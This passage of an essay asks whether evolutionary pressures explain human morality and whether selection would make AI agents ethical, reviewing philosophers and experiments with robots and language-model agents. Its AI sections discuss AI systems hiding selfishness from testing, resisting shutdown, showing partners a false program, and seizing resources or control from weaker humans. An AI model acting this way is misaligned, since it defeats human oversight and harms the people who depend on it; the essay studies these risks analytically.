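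The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Street assumes all our moral judgements are contaminated, which is part of what she has to prove. People also began physics with evolved intuitions about how things move, many of which turned out to be wrong. But physicists could correct their intuitions with experiments, while moral reasoning depends more on consistency. A father who notices that he cares more about his daughter than about a stranger's could become consistent by caring more about the stranger's daughter or less about his own. Consistency alone doesn't rule out the second option, even though it seems monstrous.

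### Ethics without independent moral facts

Street avoids her own dilemma by denying that any moral facts are independent of our attitudes. She describes one such view, a form of constructivism, on which a mother has a reason to care for her son if she would still judge that she did after making her values consistent with each other and with the facts. On this view, it's no coincidence that evolved judgements are often true, because their truth depends on the values people start with. Street writes that "before life began, nothing was valuable." People can still make moral mistakes. For example, a man who thinks outsiders matter less is mistaken if he would give up this belief after thinking it through.

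A father might think everything through and still give his daughter's welfare no weight. On Street's view, if his values were fully consistent, he would have no reason to feed her. Street can reply that very few real fathers are like this, and that everyone else has reasons of their own to stop him. But most people think he would also be wrong about what he ought to do.

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher treats ethics as a social technology. Early humans cared about each other enough to live together, but not enough to do so smoothly. Kitcher uses the term "altruism failure" for cases where someone ignores another person's wishes when he could have responded to them. He thinks people discussed these failures around the campfire and agreed on rules to remedy them. For example, a rule that parents must feed their children makes a careless father behave more like a loving one.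 On this view, moral progress means solving these problems better, not discovering independent truths.

This is a plausible account of what many moral rules do, but Hume's gap remains between that and what people should do. A careless father can accept that the rules arose to remedy altruism failures and still ask why he should help remedy them. Kitcher could answer that everyone benefits from living in a group where people follow the rules. That is close to the Epicurean view that justice is a pact for mutual advantage, and neither explains why someone who would benefit more from breaking the rules should follow them.

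### Those who can give nothing back

All of these views face a difficult test in people's concern for those who can't return a favour or take revenge, such as a caged hen or a starving child in a distant country. Neither is party to an Epicurean pact, so an Epicurean owes them nothing, a conclusion Hermarchus accepted for animals.

Buchanan and Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that Kitcher's theory also depends too much on mutual benefit. Kitcher suggests that rich countries have a practical reason to treat the poor better, because modern technology has made violent retaliation easier, and that domestic animals have joined an extended cooperative society. Buchanan and Powell reply that most of the harm from global inequality falls on the poor, and that people still profit from exploiting animals. Kitcher could instead count any neglect of another creature's needs as an altruism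 failure, even if nobody gains by correcting it. This would include the hen, but then mutual benefit would no longer explain why people should care about her.

Under constructivism, whether someone has a reason to care about a hen's pain can depend on the person. If a woman thinks her own pain is bad because of how it feels, and believes that a hen's pain feels similar, consistency gives her a reason to care about the hen. But a man who had considered all this and still didn't care wouldn't be making a mistake. A realist can say he is mistaken because the hen's suffering is bad whatever he thinks, but then has to explain how anyone knows this.

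Many people do care about those who can give nothing back. Buchanan and Powell point to laws against animal cruelty, bans on some research on great apes, international human rights and public spending on people with severe disabilities. They also cite surveys in which nearly half of people worldwide reported helping a stranger. These surveys rely on self-reports, and people who support laws against cruelty often buy meat from factory farms. But the laws do exist and cost money to enforce.

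Buchanan and Powell argue that evolution doesn't explain this wider concern, and they consider several ways in which it might:

- **Direct advantage.** Early groups that refused to exploit animals would have lost food, skins and labour to their rivals.
- **Showing off.** Generosity might attract mates, as a peacock's tail does, but nobody has shown that caring about distant strangers brings enough of an advantage to outweigh what it costs.
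- **A by-product.** Female spotted hyenas have a greatly enlarged clitoris, apparently because selection for aggression raised their testosterone. That side effect came with its cause, whereas humans had the relevant mental abilities for tens of thousands of years before inclusive moralities became common.
- **Misplaced empathy.** Pictures of distant suffering might trigger feelings that evolved for neighbours. But empathy often fails even at close range. In the Rwandan genocide, many of the killers murdered their own neighbours with machetes.
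- **Copying.** People copy the majority, but this can't explain how inclusive views became common enough to copy.

They conclude that any good explanation has to include open-ended normativity, their term for the ability to examine moral rules and change them even when the change reduces one's reproductive success. This is broadly what Singer means by reasoning.

The by-product explanation is harder to dismiss than this suggests. Humans also had the abilities needed for astronomy long before they developed it. Selection could have produced general intelligence. Writing, trade and wealth could then have led people to use it in new ways. Buchanan and Powell accept that something like this may have happened, but point out that most of the explanation would then be historical. Their disagreement with evolutionary theorists is partly about what counts as an evolutionary explanation.

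In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell (2016) propose that people become hostile to outsiders if they grow up with signs of threat from other groups, and can develop more inclusive moralities if they don't. In their book, they call inclusive morality a luxury good, which people may lose if harsh conditions return or if people come to believe those conditions have returned.

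The philosopher Sauer thinks this concedes too much to evolutionary conservatives, who hold that some progressive reforms conflict with human psychology. If inclusive morality needs safe and prosperous conditions, it will be unrealistic in the places that need it most. Buchanan and Powell could reply that people can change these conditions by preventing wars and reducing poverty, whereas they couldn't change a fixed human nature. Other critics object that a lack of fear doesn't explain concern. Few people are afraid of hens, but most still won't pay more for eggs from hens that live outdoors.

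Wider moral concern is a problem for Street's first step, at least if selection had little to do with it, but it doesn't establish realism. Some realists, including Michael Huemer, explain moral progress as growing insight into moral truth. A simpler explanation for some groups is that they gained enough power to demand better treatment. Animals can't do that, so concern for them is better evidence that moral arguments sometimes change people's minds. Constructivists can accept this too, since they also think people can reason their way to new moral beliefs.

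If an evolutionary explanation were enough to discredit a moral belief, people should be more confident that they owe something to a caged hen than that they owe special care to their own children. Singer's argument against Street comes close to this conclusion. Most people are far surer of their duty to their children, and would probably give up the argument before the belief. A debunker will reply that evolved parents would react this way whether or not the belief was true.

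## Would machine minds develop ethics for the same reasons?

Humans may one day depend on the moral concern of far more powerful machines, as caged hens now depend on that of humans. If cooperation gave humans their moral faculties, it might do the same for artificial agents, meaning programs or robots that choose actions. How likely this is depends on what "having ethics" means and how machines would acquire them.

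### Three meanings and three routes

A care robot might never lie to its patient simply because a filter blocks every false sentence. Its behavior would then only conform to the norm against lying. A robot moved by the norm would also avoid misleading the patient in ways the filter misses, such as giving a true but carefully incomplete answer. A robot might also be able to justify and revise the norm. It could explain why patients need the truth, and ask whether the norm requires it to tell this patient about his surprise party.

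A machine could have some of these abilities without the others. It might be motivated by a norm it cannot explain, as young children often are, or be able to explain every moral theory without being motivated by any of them.

Machines could acquire ethics through selection, if the agents that behaved well were the ones that people or other machines copied. They could also learn it from human culture, such as the text used to train a language model, or engineers could design it into them. These routes overlap in practice, since engineers choose the training text and companies keep the models that sell.

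Only selection would give machines ethics for the same reasons humans have it. A program that learns from human writing can pick up a norm of sharing without ever needing a partner, but it can pick up fraud and excuses for cruelty the same way. Pereira, in *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, regards moral rules as mechanisms that help societies flourish, and thinks people who understood them well enough could transfer them to machines by design. He studies which abilities help populations of programs cooperate, such as working out what one should have done differently.

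### The hopeful argument

The argument that selection will make machines ethical runs roughly as follows:

1. Among agents that keep dealing with each other, those that cooperate tend to do better.
2. Artificial agents will keep dealing with each other and with people.
3. Agents that do better will leave more copies, so cooperative agents will become more common.
4. Reliable cooperation requires something like a conscience.
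5. Artificial agents will therefore develop ethics.

In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) argues that machines would develop ethics for much the same reason people did. He compares moral codes to grammars, because people inherit a readiness to learn one but have to learn the particular one their society uses. He thinks these codes evolved because societies did well when their members followed rules that went against their own interests and common sense. He expects robots with consciences to eventually appear and thrive too, but thinks most societies of machines would first ruin themselves by fighting. He therefore wants engineers to build consciences into machines now, and thinks intelligent machines would see the point of having one.

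Hall advises against special rules that protect humans, because machines smarter than their makers would find loopholes. He wants to give machines a universal ethics that is as valuable to them as to us. They might well value one, since they will probably build machines smarter than themselves and then have the same problem.

However, Hall's theory gives humans little reassurance. A moral code survives if the society that follows it prospers, and he notes that viable human codes have often allowed slavery. A society of machines might prosper if its members were scrupulously honest with each other but had no concern for people. Hall also warns that people who tinker with their moral codes begin by making the codes fit their own interests better. Machines that could edit their consciences might do the same.

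Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that wealth makes cooperation easier. He imagines two pairs of foragers, one that shares food and one that doesn't. In each pair, one forager makes a large kill and the other finds nothing. The sharer gives away meat she could hardly have used, and her partner survives. In the other pair, the unlucky forager dies. When their luck reverses, the sharer's partner feeds her, but the forager who kept everything has no partner left to feed her and dies too. Vallstrom thinks advanced AIs would be under the same pressure to cooperate, and that extra resources would bring them less and less benefit.

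If benefit grows with the logarithm of wealth, as some studies of income and life satisfaction have found, the rich can help the poor while losing very little themselves. When a machine with a million units of wealth gives one unit to someone who has only one, the recipient gains about 700,000 times as much benefit as the machine loses.

But selection depends on how many copies a machine leaves, not on how satisfied it is. A machine with twice as many computers can run twice as many copies of itself, so its returns may not diminish at all. Vallstrom points out that no population can keep growing exponentially, because each member takes up space. That limits how fast any design can spread, but when space is short, a design that takes more of it still leaves more copies. He also suggests that restraint could explain why nobody has seen signs of older civilisations or their machines colonising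 whole galaxies. The lack of signs would be some evidence for his view if such machines exist, but they may not.

### Do machines meet the conditions for cooperation?

Premise 1 holds only if, among other conditions, the same partners meet repeatedly. A program that handles one order and shuts down has no future dealings of its own to protect. But its design may handle millions of orders, and a design that cheats will lose customers, so selection could still favour honesty. The exception is an agent that could gain so much by cheating once that it would no longer need anyone's cooperation, for example by taking permanent control of the power supply.

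Agents also have to recognise whom they are dealing with. A program that has cheated can return under a new name, which makes this harder for programs than for people, but programs can also inspect each other, which may make it easier. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs that play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma but can first find out how the other player would respond to them. One kind, the conditional cooperator, cooperates with anyone who would cooperate with it. Another, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only if the other player's cooperation depends on its own.

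With the usual payoffs, these programs get 3 points each when they meet one another, and constant defectors can't exploit them. Cooperation can therefore benefit even strangers who will never meet again. But against a program that always cooperates, the conditional cooperator gets 3 points and the reciprocal cooperator gets 5. Danielson thought reciprocal cooperation was the more rational of the two. If he was right, the most successful "moral" machines would exploit anyone who cooperated with them unconditionally.

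Danielson's programs were short enough to inspect, but a large neural network consists of billions of numbers, and no one can predict how it will behave by reading them. An agent might also show its partner one program and run another.

Retaliation deters only those it can hurt. A machine with copies in several countries loses little if someone destroys one of them. But it still needs electricity, chips and repairs, so whoever controls these can hurt it.

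The partners' relative power matters too. In a 2022 lecture at Oxford, the philosopher Peter Railton described a task in which two chimpanzees both have to pull on a board to bring food within reach. If the food is in two separate dishes, both eat. If it is in one tray, the dominant chimpanzee takes everything, and the subordinate won't help again. The dominant chimpanzee loses by being greedy only because it can't move the board alone.

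Finally, selection needs heritable variation. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so most differences between AI systems come from changes that engineers make on purpose. Companies also borrow ideas from each other and redesign systems from scratch, so the history of AI systems is less like a family tree. Both points weaken premise 3. Where selection acts, kin selection could be very strong, because exact copies of a program share whatever makes it helpful. A copy that shut itself down to keep two others running would help its own design spread. Kin selection would therefore favour great loyalty among copies, but not towards people.

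### When humans are the weaker party

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing, because we could take whatever we wanted. For Hume, justice exists because it is useful to those who practise it, and the stronger side would have no use for it here. Hermarchus had reached a similar conclusion about animals because they couldn't make agreements, whereas Hume's creatures might understand an agreement but would have nothing to bargain with.

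He thought animals were plainly in this situation. He added that Europeans had imagined themselves just as superior to Native Americans, and had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. The example is a warning about his theory, since people who believe others can't resist them may stop being gentle as well as just.

If machines became powerful enough, humans would be in the position of the weak creatures in Hume's example. Machines might keep strict rules of property among themselves while humans kept their houses only as long as the machines allowed. Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume describes these creatures in social-sounding terms such as command, obedience and possession, but denies that they and their masters form a society. Similarly, machines could take requests from people and give them food and housing without being bound to them by any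 rule of justice.

Hume's case is extreme because the weaker creatures in it can never resist. Humans might be much weaker than machines and still be able to do some damage. Suppose a machine could increase its resources by 5% by seizing everything people own. The seizure would be a bad bet if people had a 10% chance of destroying everything the machine had, but not if they had a 1% chance. Deterrence could therefore work between very unequal parties, but it would weaken as the machines became better protected.

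Weak humans would otherwise depend on the machines' sympathy, which Hume called humanity. People sympathize with the helpless partly because their ancestors had to care for infants. A machine that learned to cooperate by trading with its equals would have no such history, so its sympathy would have to come from human culture or from its designers. Even Vallstrom, who expects advanced AIs to be cooperative, thinks they probably wouldn't contact us because they would gain almost nothing from it, which he compares to not having helped the dinosaurs.

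Hall discusses a rule that might protect humans: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." A machine that expects to meet stronger machines might want everyone to follow it. But treating humans well would help the machine only if the stronger ones noticed and cared, and they would be just as tempted to ignore the rule. Hall doubts that anyone can derive such a rule from logic alone, because people can call almost any law universal, including one that puts redheaded white men first.

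### Competition and selfish machines

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects selection to make machines morally worse. He argues that competition between companies and between countries will largely decide which AIs spread, and that selection tends to favour selfishness. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. Like the wearer of Glaucon's ring, the rival's agent can break the law when it won't be caught, so it has more options and will generally do better. Other companies will copy the rival or go out of business, even if none of them wanted agents like this.

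Hendrycks also expects this to happen quickly, because AI generations could be very short. At one generation a day, a design with a 1% advantage would grow from 5% to 95% of the population in less than twenty months. But selection can act on a generation only after its agents have had time to succeed or fail, and a company may need months to find out which of its agents made money.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates this argument, defines selfish traits as ones that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs have behaved selfishly, even if they only did what people asked. AIs could also be selfish while cooperating closely with each other. Hendrycks's conclusion and the hopeful argument could therefore both be correct, because machines could be ethical towards each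 other and ruthless towards people.

### Are machines more like dogs?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that Hendrycks relies on two different ideas of selection. Lewontin's three conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so they cover dog breeding as well as life in the wild. But selection in the wild tends to produce animals that put themselves first, while breeders have made dogs meek and obedient, largely by not breeding from the ones that bite. They argue that AI systems are selected as dogs are, because people decide what to build, test and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

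Boudry and Friederich don't think market competition changes this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want to survive the flight and regulators set standards. The comparison is weaker for AI agents. Passengers themselves die in a crash, whereas an agent that cheats for its owner mostly harms other people, and the owner may be pleased with it. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select the most lethal machines.

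Breeders can also select only for what they notice. Suppose that 1% of new systems are openly selfish, another 1% are selfish but hide it, and testing removes 90% of the open cases but only 10% of the hidden ones. Testing then cuts selfish systems from 2% to about 1% of the total, but nine out of ten of those that remain are the hidden kind. If hidden selfishness also made systems more profitable, it could spread.

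Boudry and Friederich answer that a machine would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers ever reacting effectively. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but selfishness could have another source. Boudry and Friederich mention, but set aside, the argument that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. A machine might therefore resist being switched off even if it had never been selected for survival.

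Boudry and Friederich's main concession is that selection could produce dangerous, power-hungry machines if AIs "go feral", as domestic animals do when they escape and choose their own mates. Such AIs would copy themselves without supervision, vary, and compete for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent machines might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would remove Hendrycks's reason for expecting selfishness, but also the breeders who preferred obedience. The result would then depend on the goals the machines already had.

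The comparison with dogs also undermines the hopeful argument. If people decide which machines to copy, machines will develop whatever traits their buyers and regulators reward, rather than becoming ethical because ethics helps them deal with each other. Those traits could include honesty and kindness, but people who select for obedience will get machines that obey bad orders too. Railton finds machines that can resist human control spooky, but he also finds machines that can't resist it very spooky, given what some people would tell them to do.

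### Does moral motivation need feeling?

A machine could behave well for any of these reasons without being moved by moral norms. Sentimentalists think that being moved requires some kind of feeling. In an appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume argues that reason can show which actions help or harm people, but that this knowledge would leave us indifferent if we didn't already care about human happiness. He gives the example of a man who exercises to stay healthy, and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but can't give a further reason for hating pain. Hume concludes that reason never supplies our ultimate goals.

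Hume also compares the emperor Nero, who had his mother killed, to a young tree that grows over its parent and destroys it. The relations between parent and offspring are the same, but nobody blames the tree. He thinks this shows that wrongness depends on the feelings of those who consider the act and is not a relation that reason could discover. A rationalist can answer that Nero knew what he was doing and the tree didn't, and that reason can discover this difference.

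Hume's *Treatise* reports the rationalist view that some actions are fitting and others unfitting, by standards that are the same for every rational being. If this view is right, machines wouldn't need feelings or a history of cooperation to discover ethics. A sufficiently rational machine would see that cruelty is wrong, much as it would see that a proof is valid. This would be especially good for humans who had nothing to offer machines, because their weakness wouldn't affect the argument against cruelty.

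The difficulty is explaining why a machine that sees something is wrong would refuse to do it. It's easy to imagine a machine that can state every argument against cruelty and is cruel anyway. People with psychopathic traits seem to be a milder human example. Rationalists can reply that many such people also neglect their own future interests, so their reasoning may be faulty too. They can also say that a machine that really grasped a reason not to be cruel would be moved by it, but then we could only tell whether it had grasped the reason by watching what it did.

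Hume's argument shows that reasoning needs goals it can't supply by itself, but not that a machine would have to be conscious. In humans these goals come with feelings, but a chess program acts on its goal whether or not winning feels like anything. A machine could similarly give weight to people's happiness without feeling pity. Sentimentalists may object that this only imitates caring. That is a reasonable objection to calling the machine virtuous, but it matters more to the people it protects whether the weight is large and lasting.

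### Railton's account of moral sensitivity

Railton doesn't think an agent needs feelings or consciousness to respond to harm, risk, consent, fairness and deception. He uses "agent" to mean a system with states that work like goals and beliefs, which can compare possible actions, choose one, watch what happens and adjust. He compares this to conversation, where a program can detect what a speaker wants and reply usefully, though it may lack full understanding. Similarly, an agent might respond well to moral features of a situation without being a full moral agent.

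Railton doesn't think engineers can achieve this by writing rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law says that a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A robot that followed it couldn't let anyone drive to work, because they might crash, but couldn't lock them in, because that is also harmful. Railton argues that better rules wouldn't be enough, just as a perfect grammar of Finnish wouldn't enable him to speak the language. An agent also has to notice when a rule applies and judge what it requires. He thinks machines could learn these skills, as they have learned others that nobody knew how to program.

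Railton also doesn't want agents simply to satisfy the preferences of whoever is nearby. A home health companion might see signs of depression in a patient who refuses his medication, and it would need enough independence to argue with him. A machine that independent might also overrule him when he is right. Railton accepts that this independence is dangerous, but people already trust human nurses partly because they don't do everything a patient asks.

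Railton expects artificial agents to need ethics among themselves for much the same reasons as humans. They too could gain by working together and lose by fighting over the results, and they might foresee this by simulating the consequences far ahead. But foresight alone doesn't remove the temptation to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so Railton adds dispositions that seem to have helped humans, including cooperating by default, caring about their reputation, and having some direct concern for others.

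Even a little direct concern for others can make a large difference. Suppose ten agents share a resource, and when one takes an extra unit, it gains 2 points but all ten lose 1 point each. The taker gains 1 point overall, while the other nine lose 9 in total. An agent that cares only about itself will take the unit, but one that weighs others' losses at more than a ninth of its own will leave it.

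Direct concern is also the part of Railton's account that could protect humans if they became much weaker than machines, since it doesn't depend on what humans could offer in return. But machines' need to cooperate with each other doesn't explain why they would have that concern for people. They would have to get it from human culture or from their designers, and then keep it once they could revise their own norms. A machine that asked why its rules protected only other machines might extend them to people, as Singer would hope. But if it asked why its rules protected people at all, it would already need to care about people to find an answer, unless the rationalists are right that reason alone could provide one.

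## What have experiments with artificial agents shown?

Researchers were evolving cooperation in artificial agents well before language models existed, so there is already some evidence on whether selection could make machines ethical. In all of these experiments, researchers copied the agents and decided what counted as success, whereas the programs in the digital soups reproduced on their own. Researchers often also chose the behaviours that selection could pick from. We can learn more about selection from the experiments in which they settled less in advance.

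### Robots that share food

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated small wheeled robots and let selection shape most of their behaviour. Each robot's genes were 33 numbers that set the strengths of the connections between its sensors and its wheels. The numbers were random at first, so the first robots moved around aimlessly. Groups of eight spent a minute at a time in an arena with eight pieces of food, which they could push to a white wall. A robot that delivered food either kept the reward or gave it up, depending on its genes. If it gave the reward up, the other seven shared a reward that was usually larger.

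The researchers set both rewards, so they knew the cost c and the benefit b exactly, which biologists almost never know for real animals. They controlled relatedness, r, by cloning. In a group with seven copies of one robot and one of another, two robots picked at random have a 75% chance of being clones, so r is 0.75. By Hamilton's rule, sharing should spread whenever r is greater than c/b.

The researchers tried five values of r with five values of c/b, and let 20 populations evolve for 500 generations under each combination. Sharing became common whenever r was above c/b and rare whenever it was below. When the two were equal, the robots went on sharing about half of their food, as they had at the start. Mathematicians often derive the rule by assuming that each mutation has only a small effect, but it worked in these robots even though over 40% of the single mutations tested changed foraging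 performance by more than a quarter.

Relatedness mattered in other robot experiments too. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes one in which robots could push small tokens alone or large tokens together. Large tokens rewarded the whole group, while a small one rewarded only the robot that pushed it. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, and related robots cooperated on the large ones. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports on robots that couldn't remember what a partner had done and so couldn't reciprocate. They evolved to help often if their partners were clones. Robots with random partners became good foragers but helped even less than they would have by accident, apparently because they avoided each other.

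These experiments are good evidence that selection can produce helping from random beginnings, but the designers made helping easy. In the food experiment, one output of each robot's network already controlled sharing, so the robots didn't have to discover it. The robots were altruistic only in the biological sense, and nothing in their 33 genes could represent a norm.

### Instructions that mutate

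An agent that runs on a language model can already reason and follow instructions before selection begins, but researchers can still let its instructions evolve. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* with populations of twenty agents. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task.

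Each agent did arithmetic with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. One market charged agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no penalty for wrong answers but charged one unit for every token, or short piece of text, an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a successful agent's prompt that Claude had rewritten. Claude's instructions were only to vary the prompt, and neither Claude nor the agents were told how the market paid.

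After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes and fallen from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. In the second market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens, the starting average, lost 209 units a round and used up its opening balance of 1,000 in five rounds. One that wrote 160 tokens, the final average, lasted until the seventeenth. By then the surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

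Language models calculate better when they write out the steps, so agents that saved money by skipping the steps also made more mistakes, even though nobody had selected for wrong answers. If AI companies are like dog breeders, they too may reward one trait and get another that they never wanted. A real customer would probably notice that nine answers in ten were wrong, but many faults are harder to see.

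Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations without any payments, replacing two random agents each round. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this could have been chance, but if it was real, about half of the improvement in the first market came from the way Claude rewrites prompts and the rest from selection. Without such a comparison, researchers can easily mistake the effects of a model's habits for evolution.

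### Advice from the survivors

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave twelve agents 10 units each. In every round the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received double that amount. No two agents met twice, so they couldn't repay each other directly. But a giver could see how generous its partner had been in the previous round, and how generous that partner's partner had been before that. After 12 rounds, the richest six survived and six new agents joined. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies.

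Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more and ended up richer on average. Those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those running on GPT-4o became slightly poorer in all five runs. One Claude strategy from the first generation began by giving 40%, and one from the tenth began by giving 62%. One GPT-4o strategy from the first generation began by giving 20%, and one from the tenth began by giving 6%.

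Even Claude's agents succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave 50% to 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum of early generosity, much as tit-for-tat needs a large enough cluster, though five runs are too few to establish this.

In another version of the experiment, agents could give up some of their own resources to take resources away from others. The option helped Claude's agents, who almost never used it. Gemini's agents punished each other in about 14% of their encounters and became much poorer.

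It's unclear how much of this was due to selection. The robots' genes changed at random, whereas each new agent read the advice and thought about how to improve it. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and new GPT-4o agents less generous. The same trends might therefore have appeared if the researchers had chosen the survivors at random. They acknowledge this possibility but didn't test it.

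### Do later models behave differently?

Other researchers have asked language models to write strategies in advance and used selection only to sort them. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced a test of this kind for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated it with the newer models GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

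Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into short programs. Twelve simulated agents, four with each attitude, played the game. Agents with higher scores were more likely to be copied, and the copies replaced other agents until all twelve had the same attitude. If scores had made no difference, each attitude would have taken over in a third of the runs.

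Aggression took over in an average of 13% of runs with both the newer and older models, while cooperation took over in 48% with the newer models and 47% with the older ones. The newer models were about as cooperative overall, though individual models differed. OpenAI's model was the least cooperative in Vallinder and Hughes's game, but its GPT-5.4 Mini was among the most cooperative in this one. The games also differed, so this may not reflect a change in the models.

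Cooperation was also less robust than these averages suggest. When eight of the twelve agents started as aggressive and every move had a 10% chance of going wrong, aggressive strategies took over in about 65% of runs, almost exactly what chance alone would produce. Cooperative strategies did better when moves never went wrong, partly because the models wrote poor aggressive strategies. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro criticised and rewrote their own strategies, the aggressive ones earned over 90% as much as the cooperative ones.

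In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that selfish attitudes came to dominate in larger groups and everyone did badly. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote thousands of strategies, half meant to serve the group and half to serve the agent itself. The researchers then simulated 512 users who compared results with random others and tended to copy those doing better. Users could copy another user's choice of model and attitude, but not the exact strategy.

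One of their three games shows why group size matters. Each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a common fund, which is doubled and divided equally among the group. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half a unit. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back only about 0.03, although the group as a whole still gains. Players saw only how many others had contributed, so they couldn't retaliate against a particular free-rider as a tit-for-tat player would. GPT-5.4 Mini took part in both studies, so the contrast probably has more to do with the games than with how new the models are.

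### A simulated tribe

In *Why Are We Moral*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) wrote their agents' moral attitudes themselves, which left less for selection to produce than in the other experiments. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini and lived as hunter-gatherers who could collect plants, hunt together, talk, share food, rob each other and have children. Each run started with two agents of each of four types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, kin-focused agents cared about their families, reciprocal agents cared about those who showed similar concern for others, and universal agents cared about everyone. Children always inherited their parents' type.

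After 80 steps, the universal type still had living members in 12 of 20 runs, the reciprocal type in 10, the kin-focused type in 8 and the selfish type in 4. But the order depended on the conditions. When food was plentiful and agents could see each other's types, kin-focused agents survived in six of eight runs, and selfish and reciprocal agents in two each. Kin-focused agents also did best under these conditions with two other models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. When agents couldn't see each other's types, universal agents survived in all four runs and selfish agents in none.

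Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging others. A reciprocal agent may mistake a friend for an enemy, whereas a universal agent helps without having to decide which is which. This explanation is plausible. They also claim that universal agents did best when there was less time to talk, but by their own counts, reciprocal agents survived in three of those four runs and universal agents in only two. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

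The selfish agents also failed partly because their neglected children died. The researchers defined these agents as having children but not looking after them, in a world where newborns usually need food from their parents. A selfish agent that fed its own children might have done much better, although the researchers would then have classed it as kin-focused.

### Have the models just read about cooperation?

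Unlike the robots, the language models in all these experiments had already learned from human writing, including moral advice, stories about loyalty and decades of articles about the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that plays tit-for-tat may have learned it from people who had read Axelrod. Its cooperation would then be a product of human evolution and culture, so an experiment that began with such a model couldn't show that cooperation had evolved in machines.

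*The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) reports an experiment in which the description of the Prisoner's Dilemma changed but the payoffs stayed the same. GPT-4 cooperated as much as possible when the prompt described a chat between friends, and as little as possible when it described a meeting between chief executives, a conference of industry leaders or a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion.

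Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) ran a more thorough test in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They used four openly available 2024 models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. When they named the game and asked for a move without any reasoning, the three larger models cooperated in all 50 rounds. Removing the name made no difference, and doubling every payoff and adding one, which leaves the incentives the same, made little difference. But when they also renamed the two moves "Circle" and "Square", the larger models' cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. In six new dilemmas with random payoffs and the same neutral names, it was between 0% and 39%.

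The larger models were evidently responding mostly to the words "cooperate" and "defect". Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found an internal shift towards cooperation in the smallest model, but only when those words were used. The shift was present before the model was trained to follow instructions, so it probably came from the text used in its earlier training.

The same three models responded to their partner's behavior as well as to the words. They stopped cooperating when their partner was the smallest model, which almost always defected in the named game. Without the familiar words, the models didn't reliably play in their own interests either. In 48 random games, the share in which they played close to a stable solution ranged from 0% to 42%, depending on the model, so some of the lost cooperation may have been confusion.

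Newer models seem to depend less on recognising the game. In one version of Zúñiga Bolívar's test, the prompt presented the dilemma as an ordinary situation, such as a trade negotiation, without terms from game theory. Aggression then took over in an average of 15% of runs instead of 5%, still well below the one third expected by chance. But the training data also covers trade negotiations, so this rules out only the simplest form of the problem. *CoopEval* (2026), which compares several social dilemmas, reports that models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suggests that this is because the game is simple or appears often in the training data. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that even the format of the personality description in a prompt can change how often an agent cooperates.

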